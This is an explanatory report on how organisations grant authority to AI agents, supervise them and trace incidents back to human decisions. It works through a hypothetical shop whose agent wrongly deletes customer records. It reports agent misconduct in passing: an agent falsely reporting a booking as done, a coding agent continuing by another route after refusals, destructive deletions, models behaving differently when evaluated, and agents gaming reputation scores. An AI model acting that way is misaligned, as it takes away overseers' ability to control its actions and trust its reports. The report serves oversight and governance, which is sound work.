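# Delegating authority to autonomous AI systems and tracing their actions back to human decisions after an incident

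## What it means to give an AI agent authority

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal, with little or no human instruction between them. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can run commands, edit files, send messages, pay invoices or change a live database, and organisations now use agents for all of these. Somebody has to decide how much an agent may do without asking. If the agent does damage, somebody has to work out what happened and whose decisions made it possible.

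Definitions of an agent differ somewhat. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, notes that no consensus exists and lists common features instead, such as some independent planning and action over several steps. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, emphasises that the model directs its own process and tool use, whereas older automation followed a fixed script. Anthropic's criterion matters more to anyone investigating an incident, because it means that nobody wrote the steps down beforehand.

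### How one run unfolds

Suppose an online shop for bicycle parts keeps its customers in a database. Over the years, its staff have added fake customers to test the checkout page. An analyst tells the company's AI agent, "Clean up the test records in the customer database."

The model only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot act on the database directly. The scaffold, which some developers call a harness, is the ordinary software around the model that feeds it inputs, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a request by the agent to run something outside the model, such as a command, a search or a payment.

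*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a task. The scaffold first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, a description of the working environment and, at the end, the user's message. The model responds with either a tool call or a final answer. The scaffold runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

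In the shop, the run might go as follows. The model generates the reasoning that real customers would not have an email address at the shop's own domain, so records with such an address are probably tests. It issues a tool call to count them, and the database returns 412. It requests a sample of ten, and all ten have joke names and no deliveries. It then issues a command to delete all 412 records. The database confirms the deletion, and the model writes a message to the analyst reporting that 412 test records were removed. However, 31 of the deleted records belonged to employees who also bought from the shop, and two of those employees were waiting for refunds.

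The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text the model wrote while working out what to do. The transcript is the full record of the run, including its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the outside world when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent can end its run by saying that the flight is booked when the airline's database has no reservation. The shop's agent misidentified the records, although it got the number right.

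### Capability, authority and autonomy

An AI agent's authority is what it is permitted to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) strictly distinguishes authority from capability. For example, a research agent may be able to construct a valid order to a stockbroker but not be permitted to place it. Likewise, the agent's ability to delete the 31 employees' records does not establish that it was permitted to delete them. The paper also distinguishes enforced limits from instructions in the prompt, which may influence what the model does but do not by themselves create such limits.

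The shop had this problem. The analyst's instruction covered only test records, but the agent's database credential (a key, token or password that a system accepts as proof of permission) allowed it to delete any customer. The only safeguard against deleting real customers was a guess about email addresses.

IMDA instead groups authority and capabilities together as the agent's "action-space", which depends on the tools the agent may use and the permissions on those tools. Designers can conveniently determine the action-space from the configuration, but the concept is less useful after an incident because it has no category for actions that the configuration allowed but no person had authorised.

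Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a human deciding or approving each step. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, distinguish authority, which is the set of decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, which is how independently it makes them in practice. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capabilities, and they divide it into five levels according to the user's role. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has more autonomy than a far more capable agent that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback.

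The shop could have given the agent a read-only credential and let it search for suspicious records every night with nobody watching. That agent would have had a good deal of autonomy but hardly any authority, because it could miscount the records but not delete them. Or the shop could have let the agent delete any record it classed as out of date, but with an approval step, meaning it had to wait for a human to allow each deletion. That agent would have had broad authority and little autonomy. Using a weaker model would not have changed the agent's authority or autonomy in either case. The shop actually gave a capable model a narrow task and a wide credential, with no approval step.

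Trumpler and colleagues also looked for a link between autonomy and performance in a simulation of the beer distribution game, a management exercise in which players at successive stages of a supply chain order stock from one another. Overall, autonomy was weakly linked to cost. More autonomy helped the stages furthest from the customer and hurt the nearest ones. One simulated game is weak evidence, but it counts against the assumption that more autonomy always makes an agent better.

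An agent may also have had more or less autonomy during an incident than somebody configured. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, recommends that investigators establish the "effective autonomy" along the path that led to the incident. At one end of its range, an agent writes code that exposes private data, and a human approves and deploys it. At the other end, a user has authorised the agent to act continuously without human intervention. The damage could be the same in both cases, but a person saw and approved the harmful step only in the first.

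### The people behind a run

Delegation means handing a task to an agent together with the authority needed to do it. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Here that is the shop, and the analyst speaks for it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation more broadly, as also transferring responsibility and accountability. That is hard to accept for today's agents, which cannot cover the missing refunds with their own money or lose their jobs. IMDA's position is that the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Someone at the shop therefore still has to answer for what the agent does with its authority.

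It is less obvious who that person is, because quite a few people contributed to the run, most of them before the analyst typed anything.

| Who | What they chose in the shop's case |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model, and with it the tendency to guess or to ask when an instruction is unclear |
| Deployer (the shop's management) | Picked the product and allowed agents to work on the live customer database |
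| Engineer who sets permissions | Reused an existing account that could delete any customer, because a narrower one would have taken a day to set up |
| User (the analyst) | Wrote "clean up" without defining a test record, or saying whether to delete or archive |
| Tool provider (the firm that hosts the database) | Built a delete function that runs at once, with no confirmation and no undo |
| Contractor | Installed the scaffold a year earlier and left the approval step switched off |
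| Whoever watches the alerts | Saw a warning about a bulk deletion on a Friday afternoon and took it for maintenance |

The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer puts it to use and sets its permissions, but these roles can overlap. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also counts the people who build the scaffold as developers, so the shop's contractor may belong in two rows. IMDA places platform providers and app developers between the model developer and the deployer, and notes that one organisation can hold several of these roles. In a small company, a single engineer might set the permissions, write the tasks and receive the alerts. Feng and colleagues add that the user may be another AI agent, in which case tracing an act back to a person takes one more step.

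The model developer's choice is easy to overlook because it was made long before the task. Anthropic reports that it places Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing over making assumptions. It also reports that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. Anthropic is describing its own product, but if training has any effect on how often a model checks in, then a decision made at another firm months earlier affected whether the analyst received a question before the 412 records disappeared.

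None of these people chose to delete the 31 employees' records. Several of them could have prevented it.

### When a run becomes an incident

The most widely shared definition of an incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. As the OECD's *Name it to tame it* sets it out, an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

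- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Where the same chain of events could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so, the OECD speaks of an AI hazard.

The definition covers harm that results, directly or indirectly, from an AI system's development or use. An agent can therefore cause an incident even if every part of it worked as its builders intended, and the definition covers the choices in the table above. On a fair reading, the shop's lost records and unpaid refunds count as harm to property. If an engineer had restored the records from a backup before anyone missed them, the event would look more like a hazard. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal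 and Chan, 2025) mentions a real case of similar size, in which an agent with remote access to a user's machine made unintended changes to the system and left the computer unusable.

Every organisation that runs AI agents must decide how much authority to grant each agent, given what it can do and who will be watching. It must also decide how to find out, after an incident, which human choices led to the agent's act. These decisions depend on each other. For example, an approval step records who approved an action and when, while a credential shared by five agents makes it harder to tell which of them acted.

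### Why ordinary software logs fall short

Companies have long experience of tracing software failures, but it helps less with AI agents. If a nightly script had deleted the same 31 employees, an engineer would find the line of code that matched on the email address, look up who wrote it, and get the same result by running it again on a copy of the database. The engineer could explain nearly everything from the log and the source code. The agent's rule about email addresses appeared only in text that the model generated during that run, not in any program. A second run from the same instruction might have searched for names containing "test", or stopped to ask a question.

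*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions and found that results varied between runs on 18% of them for GPT-Sol, an OpenAI model, and on 46% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. On a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet succeeded at least once on 24 and every time on only 12. Its results varied on 25% of this larger set under the same configuration, and the choice of tasks does not explain the difference from 46%. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but results clearly do vary between runs.

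Those figures concern results, but two runs can also reach the same result by different steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures this variation separately and notes that it complicates compliance audits. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha et al., 2026) cites forensic work on an autonomous agent that identified this unpredictability as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. Running the shop's agent another hundred times would give an idea of how often it makes this mistake, but would not recover the reasoning behind the deletion that took place.

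To do that, an investigator needs the text of the original run, which an ordinary log does not contain. The database's log has an account name, a time, a delete command and the number 412. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a tool history may show that a message was sent but not which user request authorised the recipient or which company policy allowed it. A manager can ask an employee the next morning what they were thinking, but a model asked the same question generates a new answer from whatever text it is given. According to *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the only record of the agent's reasoning is "what the infrastructure captures".

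Often the infrastructure captures only part of it, or keeps it only briefly. In Codex, according to Bolin, the user's machine receives the model's reasoning as a summary and an encrypted block, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt. When a run grows too long, the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of them also encrypted, and the model continues from that list. For customers who have opted out of data retention, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both companies offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If the shop had kept no copy of its own and noticed the missing refunds at the end of the quarter, it would have been too late to get the records from the provider.

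Different companies may hold the records that survive. Chan and colleagues note that a tool provider knows only about the requests that reach its own service, while the deployer could in principle see everything the agent took in but may choose not to store it, to protect users' privacy. The firm that hosts the shop's database could confirm the deletion but would not know about the analyst's instruction.

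Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced its action, so even a complete transcript needs careful reading. If the shop's transcript contains the sentence about email addresses, that sentence is good evidence of why the agent deleted the records, but an investigator would still want to test it.

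## How organisations decide how much authority to grant

The bicycle shop's agent could delete any customer because an engineer had reused an old account to save a day's work. Nobody had decided that the agent should have that power. To make that decision deliberately, an organisation has to judge how far it can rely on the agent, how much damage a mistake could do, and whether checking the agent's actions is worthwhile. Researchers studied reliance on people and machines long before AI agents existed, mostly under the name of trust.

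### Trust and calibration

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters, and accepts the risk whether or not it can monitor or control them. The paper, which is about people at work, distinguishes trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a manager would punish any betrayal, so the employee risks little. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but staff become less willing to risk delivering any.

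Both distinctions are useful for agents. An agent with a read-only credential cannot delete customers however badly it reasons, so the shop does not need to trust it not to. An agent that deletes every record with a company email address is predictable, but the shop should still keep it away from live data. Granting authority means accepting vulnerability, and an organisation that doubts its agent can often reduce that vulnerability instead of looking for a better agent. The definition does not fit agents perfectly, because Mayer and colleagues limit it to a party that seems to act with volition, and people disagree about whether software qualifies.

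*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews how people use automated systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from this attitude. An operator can trust an autopilot and still not use it, for example because there is no time to switch it on.

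Trust in automation is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, so that people rely on the system about as much as its reliability justifies. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

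People can also trust a system as a whole without distinguishing between the things it does. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for how far a person's trust distinguishes one function of a system from another. A manager at the shop who thinks "the agent is good" has trust with low functional specificity. If the agent wrote excellent replies to customers but was poor at recognising test records, a manager relying on that single opinion would give it too much authority over the database or too little over the mailbox.

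Calibration is harder for agents than for a ship's navigation system. An agent's results vary between runs of the same task, so one successful trial proves little. Asking the agent how sure it is does not help much either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong.

### Scales of autonomy

Many organisations would like a single number for how independently an agent may act. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this idea back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined the scale into a model of types and levels of automation. Regulators and car manufacturers use a separate set of levels for driving automation.

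According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), some scales for AI agents measure the agent's performance on tasks, some the agent's role and some the user's role, so the same label can mean different things. On a scale by Morris and colleagues, "consultant" is level 2 and describes an AI that does substantial work, but only when a human calls on it. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, "consultant" is level 3 and describes the human. A company policy that allows "agents up to level 3" therefore means little unless it names the scale.

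Feng and colleagues define their five levels by what is left for the user to do:

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | When the agent turns to the user | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | It acts only on request, or after the user accepts a suggestion | Control everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Constantly, as they share the work | Edit the plan or take over any task |
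| 3 | Consultant | The agent | When it needs expertise or preferences | Comment, pause the agent and ask for changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | When it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Never | Read the activity log or switch the agent off |

In one example of the levels, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level. At level 1 the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At level 4 the agent chooses its own sources and datasets, and stops only for reasons such as a login screen or the need to confirm the report's format. At level 5 it delivers a finished report with its own data analysis.

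Because the tools stay the same in this example, the autonomy level cannot show how much damage the agent could do. In IMDA's software engineering examples, an agent that only reads files but does so without supervision has more autonomy than one that modifies files with a human approving each step. The second agent could still do far more harm if someone approved the wrong step.

An autonomy level also doesn't show how carefully the human reviews what they approve. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to do the same, and conclude that the risks are similar. They leave open how to stop people from approving requests without checking them, and how an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. The shop's agent would probably have failed to recognise that the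 deletion needed approval, because it had reasoned that the deletion was routine.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and working environment, and the developer would have to renew it after a change such as adding a tool that can manipulate a database. To find the level, evaluators would run the agent alone and then add human help, round by round, until it passed a set of tasks. This test does not fit well with the rest of the paper's argument, because the help an agent needs depends largely on its capability, whereas the level is supposed to reflect how much its developers designed it to involve the user.

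### How Google DeepMind's proposal would grant authority

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, which three Google DeepMind researchers published in February 2026, starts from the individual task rather than from a one-time rating of the agent. The delegator, which may be a person or another agent, makes a series of decisions for each task.

It begins with the properties of the task. The paper lists eleven, and these matter most for authority:

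- **Criticality** is how severe the consequences of failure would be.
- **Reversibility** is how far anyone can undo the effects. Deleting a database or sending an email to a customer is irreversible, while flagging a database entry or drafting the email is reversible.
- **Verifiability** is how hard and expensive it is to check the result. Software can check a formal proof automatically, but open-ended research needs either a highly trusted delegate or a lot of human labour.
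- **Uncertainty** covers ambiguity in the inputs and surroundings, and doubt about whether the task will succeed.
- **Contextuality** is how much background the delegate needs and how sensitive that background is.

The other properties are complexity, duration, cost, the resources required, legal and ethical constraints, and subjectivity, meaning how far success is a matter of taste. An organisation can often change these properties before it grants any authority. If the analyst at the shop had asked for a list of suspected test records, the same wrong guess about email addresses would have put 31 wrong entries on it.

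Next, the delegator divides the task until it can check the result of each piece, and it may assign some pieces to people. The paper calls this "contract-first decomposition" because the two sides agree on how to check the work before it starts. For short, predictable tasks with little at stake, the delegator can skip all this because it would take more effort than the task is worth.

Under the paper's proposal, a delegator would choose among agents and humans bidding for the work on an open market. The delegator would weigh price, speed, quality, privacy and risk, and check digital certificates of the bidders' skills. The paper distinguishes reputation, a public and verifiable history of past work, from trust, a private threshold that the delegator sets for the job at hand. An agent with an excellent reputation may still fall below the threshold for a high-stakes task. An agent could also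 game its reputation by accepting only easy work to build up a perfect record. The proposed remedies include signed credentials for particular skills, and scores for how an agent worked as well as for what it delivered.

The delegator and the delegate then agree on a role, its boundaries, a schedule of progress reports and a degree of autonomy. The delegate may have to follow a strict specification or may have authority to set its own sub-goals. For routine and reversible work, it can hold standing permissions. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, it would receive access only when needed and only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate. If it passes part of the work to another agent, it may grant that agent only the permissions that part requires.

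Responsibility moves along the chain of delegation, and each agent answers for its subcontractors. At certain points, which the paper calls "liability firebreaks", an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Today's agents cannot pay for damage themselves, so unless a company covers an agent's liability, its only meaningful option is to stop and ask.

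Permissions then change with performance, which the paper calls "graduated authority". An agent with low trust works under spending caps and compulsory oversight, while one with a high reputation works with little intervention. If an agent's score drops suddenly, or a monitoring system flags suspicious behaviour, an automatic "circuit breaker" cancels the active credentials along the whole chain. When a task fails, the system may automatically reassign reversible work, but it has to stop or call a human if the work is critical and irreversible.

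All of this is a proposal, and the paper reports no experiments. Existing standards also don't support parts of it. According to the paper, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, gives access to a tool in full or not at all, with no built-in way to grant read-only access. Another standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), accepts a task as finished without any check. An organisation can assess tasks and issue short-lived permissions today, but the market, the reputation records and the automatic contracts are much further from use in an ordinary company.

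Graduated authority is the most attractive idea in the paper and the one that most needs testing. People do earn wider powers by doing good work, but an employer can assume that an employee is the same person from one week to the next. A developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the new model would then have permissions granted on the old one's record. A reputation score would therefore need to lapse when the model or its tools change, like the certificates that Feng and colleagues propose. A footnote to the DeepMind paper also cites experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated, and others in which they changed their behaviour in response to evaluation. A clean record from supervised work is weaker evidence if the agent might behave differently without supervision.

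### Singapore's framework and two company policies

On 22 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Singapore's government launched a governance framework for organisations that use agentic AI, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from its digital development ministry, MDDI. IMDA issued a revised version in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

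Under IMDA's framework, an organisation estimates the risk of each proposed use from its likelihood and impact. Impact depends on how much error the field can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data, whether it can write as well as read, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the system, and the use of agents from outside suppliers. Access to external systems affects both impact and likelihood, because an agent can leak data or disrupt a system outside the company and can also pick up malicious instructions there. For uses that fail this assessment, IMDA suggests ordinary software that follows fixed steps.

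The organisation then sets limits on the agents it accepts. Each agent should have only the tools and data that its task requires, and staff should be able to take it offline. IMDA prefers software-enforced limits to instructions in a prompt. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This rule would not have helped the shop if the analyst also had the right to delete any customer.

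A human should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything above a limit the user has set, such as a maximum purchase price. If the approver is unreachable, the system should refuse the action. Some risk will remain after all these measures, and the organisation has to decide whether it is tolerable.

The guidance from Singapore's IMDA overlaps a good deal with *Intelligent AI Delegation*, including in its emphasis on reversibility and minimal permissions. However, IMDA leaves decisions to named people within the organisation and recommends a gradual rollout, whereas *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes letting a score automatically widen or narrow an agent's powers. IMDA's approach is easier to adopt, but it contains no thresholds, so two banks could both follow it conscientiously and give the same agent very different powers.

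The company policies that IMDA publishes alongside the framework are more definite. Dayos, a business automation company based in Singapore, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before it switched the agent on, it scored every type of request by the severity of a mistake, by whether anyone could undo the action, and by whether a human could realistically review each step. The scores led to three tiers:

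- **About 60% of requests**, such as password resets, access requests and status inquiries, go to the agent alone. It proposes a fix, and the person who made the request confirms it. Every two weeks a reviewer audits a sample of the agent's recorded reasoning.
- **About 30%**, such as repairing a faulty connection between two systems, go to the agent for diagnosis. An engineer must approve the fix before the agent carries it out.
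- **About 10%**, such as security changes and the release of new software to live systems, are off limits to the agent.

This policy is clear, and it bases the agent's freedom on the consequences of a mistake rather than on a single rating for the whole agent. Its weak point is the claim that everything in the lowest tier is fully reversible. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent gave to the wrong person, but that person will still know what they read in the meantime. The confirmation step does not help, because an impostor who requests a password reset will also confirm it. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in software licences but no error rates, so it is evidence that a company can run such a scheme, but not that the tiers are in the right place.

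The Chinese technology company Tencent sets the permissions of its coding agent, CodeBuddy, by type of tool call. By default, CodeBuddy may read files and list folders without asking. It needs approval to edit files, and that approval expires at the end of the session. It also needs approval for network requests and for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Approval for a shell command is permanent for that project or command, though CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious. For example, if a developer has approved a command that fetches documentation, a similar command that also writes a file can trigger a new request.

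These defaults spare the user many interruptions, but they are based on the assumption that reading is harmless. IMDA counts access to sensitive data as a risk in itself, and a project folder may contain passwords. Tencent says users or organisations can choose stricter settings for projects with secrets or live systems, which leaves the decision to whoever sets up the project.

Permanent approvals can also outlast the user's memory of granting them. A developer who approved a command in March may not remember in September that the agent can still run it. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) argues that reliability alone does not make delegation legitimate. Users must also be able to choose what they hand over, set limits on it, understand what the agent did and under which authority, interrupt or refuse it, and keep the skills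 they need to supervise it. These conditions come from philosophical argument and nobody has tested them as a checklist, but they identify a real failure, in which an agent's authority comes from a default setting or broad consent rather than a decision.

### When an approval step pays for itself

None of these schemes puts a price on human approval. A simple calculation can do so. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *r* the share of the loss that the organisation can recover, for instance from backups. Without review, the expected loss per action is *p·L·(1−r)*. A reviewer who catches a share *q* of harmful actions prevents that share of the loss. If each review costs *c*, approval pays when

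**q·p·L·(1−r) > c**

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose one in a thousand of the shop agent's changes to the customer database would be harmful (*p* = 0.001). Each harmful change would cost $200,000, of which backups recover 90% (*r* = 0.9). A review takes a few minutes of an engineer's time and costs $5. The expected loss without review is 0.001 × $200,000 × 0.1, or $20 per change.

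| Share of harmful acts the reviewer catches (*q*) | Share of the loss recovered (*r*) | Expected loss that review prevents | Cost of review | Does approval pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | $12 | $5 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | $4 | $5 | No |
| 0.2 | 0 | $40 | $5 | Yes |

With backups, the reviewer has to catch at least a quarter of the harmful changes to be worth the money. Without them, even a poor reviewer is well worth the money. Backups alone cut the expected loss per change from $200 to $20, while the better reviewer alone would cut it to $80. This supports the decision at Dayos to let the agent work without an engineer where mistakes are easy to undo, provided that those mistakes can in fact be undone easily.

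The formula shows which quantities matter, but it would be unwise to set permissions directly from it, partly because hardly anyone knows *p*. With the better reviewer and the backups, approval stops being worthwhile when fewer than about one change in 2,400 is harmful. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, the shop would need to see about 7,200 changes in a row without a harmful one. A shorter record can easily mislead, since an agent that makes a harmful change once in a thousand still has a 37% chance of making a thousand changes without one. Even the long record is valid only while conditions stay the same, because *p* can change with a new model, a new tool or an attacker who plants instructions where the agent will read them.

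The reviewer's catch rate, *q*, is no more stable. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has worked well before, so a company that sends every action for approval may lower *q*. The rate may also be lowest for the mistakes that matter most. A reviewer would stop a command to delete the whole database, but might well have approved the deletion of the shop's 412 records after seeing ten joke names in a sample.

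The formula also uses average losses, so it does not account for many agents making the same mistake at once. Suppose a software company runs the same agent for 1,000 shops, and each agent makes one change a night. If their failures are independent, about one shop a night suffers a harmful change, and more than five do on fewer than one night in a thousand. Now suppose all the agents share a flaw triggered by an unusual input, such as an odd date format. On 999 nights out of 1,000 nothing goes wrong, and on the remaining night all 1,000 shops lose data. The average loss per change is still $20, so the formula gives the same result in both cases. But the bad night costs $20 million even if the backups work as planned. They probably would not, because a team that can restore one database in an afternoon cannot restore a thousand that quickly.

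Copies of one model share their training, and often their instructions too, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists dependence on a few underlying models as a security threat, which it calls "cognitive monoculture". Some organisations use agents to monitor other agents, and a monitor that runs on the same model as the agent it checks may accept the same bad reasoning. Tests on ordinary errors would then overstate how often the monitor catches the errors that the two share.

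A cap on the total size of an action does not depend on any of these estimates. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests capping the value of transactions for low-trust agents, and IMDA recommends limiting how often an agent may use a tool. If the shop's database had blocked any run that deleted more than 20 customers without an engineer's approval, the command to delete 412 would have failed.

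## How human approval and supervision work in practice

If a cap had blocked the deletion of the shop's 412 records, an engineer would have received a request to approve it. The 31 employees' records would then have been safe only if the engineer noticed something wrong. How likely that is depends on what the request shows and how many similar requests the engineer has already approved that day.

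### Five ways to supervise an agent

Organisations supervise agents in five main ways, and often combine them.

| Arrangement | What the human sees | Time to decide | What the record proves later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Usually the command, sometimes with an explanation or a preview | No limit, because the agent waits | Somebody using that account allowed that request at that time |
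| Approve a plan | The intended steps, in ordinary language | No limit, before the work starts | Somebody accepted the plan, but not that the agent kept to it |
| Approve only listed actions | A prompt for actions on the list, such as deletions, and nothing for the rest | No limit for listed actions, none at all for the rest | For an unlisted action, only that somebody once wrote the list |
| Watch and interrupt | A running feed of reasoning and tool calls | Until the next tool call runs, often a few seconds | An interruption proves that somebody stepped in, but silence proves nothing |
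| Review afterwards | The result, and the transcript if anyone kept it | No limit, but the agent has already acted | Somebody accepted the result, but not that anyone authorised the steps |

Approval prompts usually show only the raw command on a single line, and some products ask whether to allow an action without giving any context, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

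This limits what an approval can prove. Suppose the shop's engineer had approved a command to delete every customer with a company email address. The record would show that someone using the engineer's account allowed the command at 3.42 p.m., but not that the engineer knew some of those customers were staff, or had even read the command. An investigator could say more if the system had also saved the exact text on the screen and how long it was there before the click, since an approval after one second is poor evidence of a decision.

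A plan can be easier to judge than a command. If the agent had written "I will treat every customer with a company email address as a test record", the engineer could have read the faulty rule in plain words. But the agent may not follow its plan. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers relied heavily on the plan when reviewing finished work, as if it were an accurate record of what the agent had done.

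Refusals can be ambiguous too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. A recorded refusal shows that somebody rejected one action, but not whether they also meant to rule out other ways of achieving the same thing.

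Reviewing an agent's work after it finishes suits programming better than most work, because the agent's code often waits in a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone must accept before they join the project. The shop's deletion took effect immediately, so a later reviewer could only have discovered the loss.

### How often people approve and interrupt

The largest published measurements come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and with the interface that other companies' software uses to access its models. To protect privacy, it had Claude classify the material instead of letting staff read it.

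At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, but users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

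The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. To interrupt a turn that long, a person has to keep watching or come back at the right moment.

A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls made through Anthropic's interface for other companies' software, and 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. A human appeared to be involved in 67% of tool calls on complex work, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks.

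Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

A 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users did reject some plans, but they may have done so because they preferred another approach, not because the plans were dangerous. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Testing whether reading requests catches mistakes requires planting a mistake for reviewers to find.

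### Whether reviewers catch planted mistakes

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command by having 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

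The testers weren't risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. Still, 13.6% is a very low rate for a command meant to be obvious. With backups in place, the shop's reviewer had to catch at least a quarter of harmful changes to be worth the cost.

The experiment also shows why the text on the screen matters as evidence. Only the wording of the prompt changed, and the dangerous command never ran. In a log of executed commands, these testers would therefore appear to have approved something harmless.

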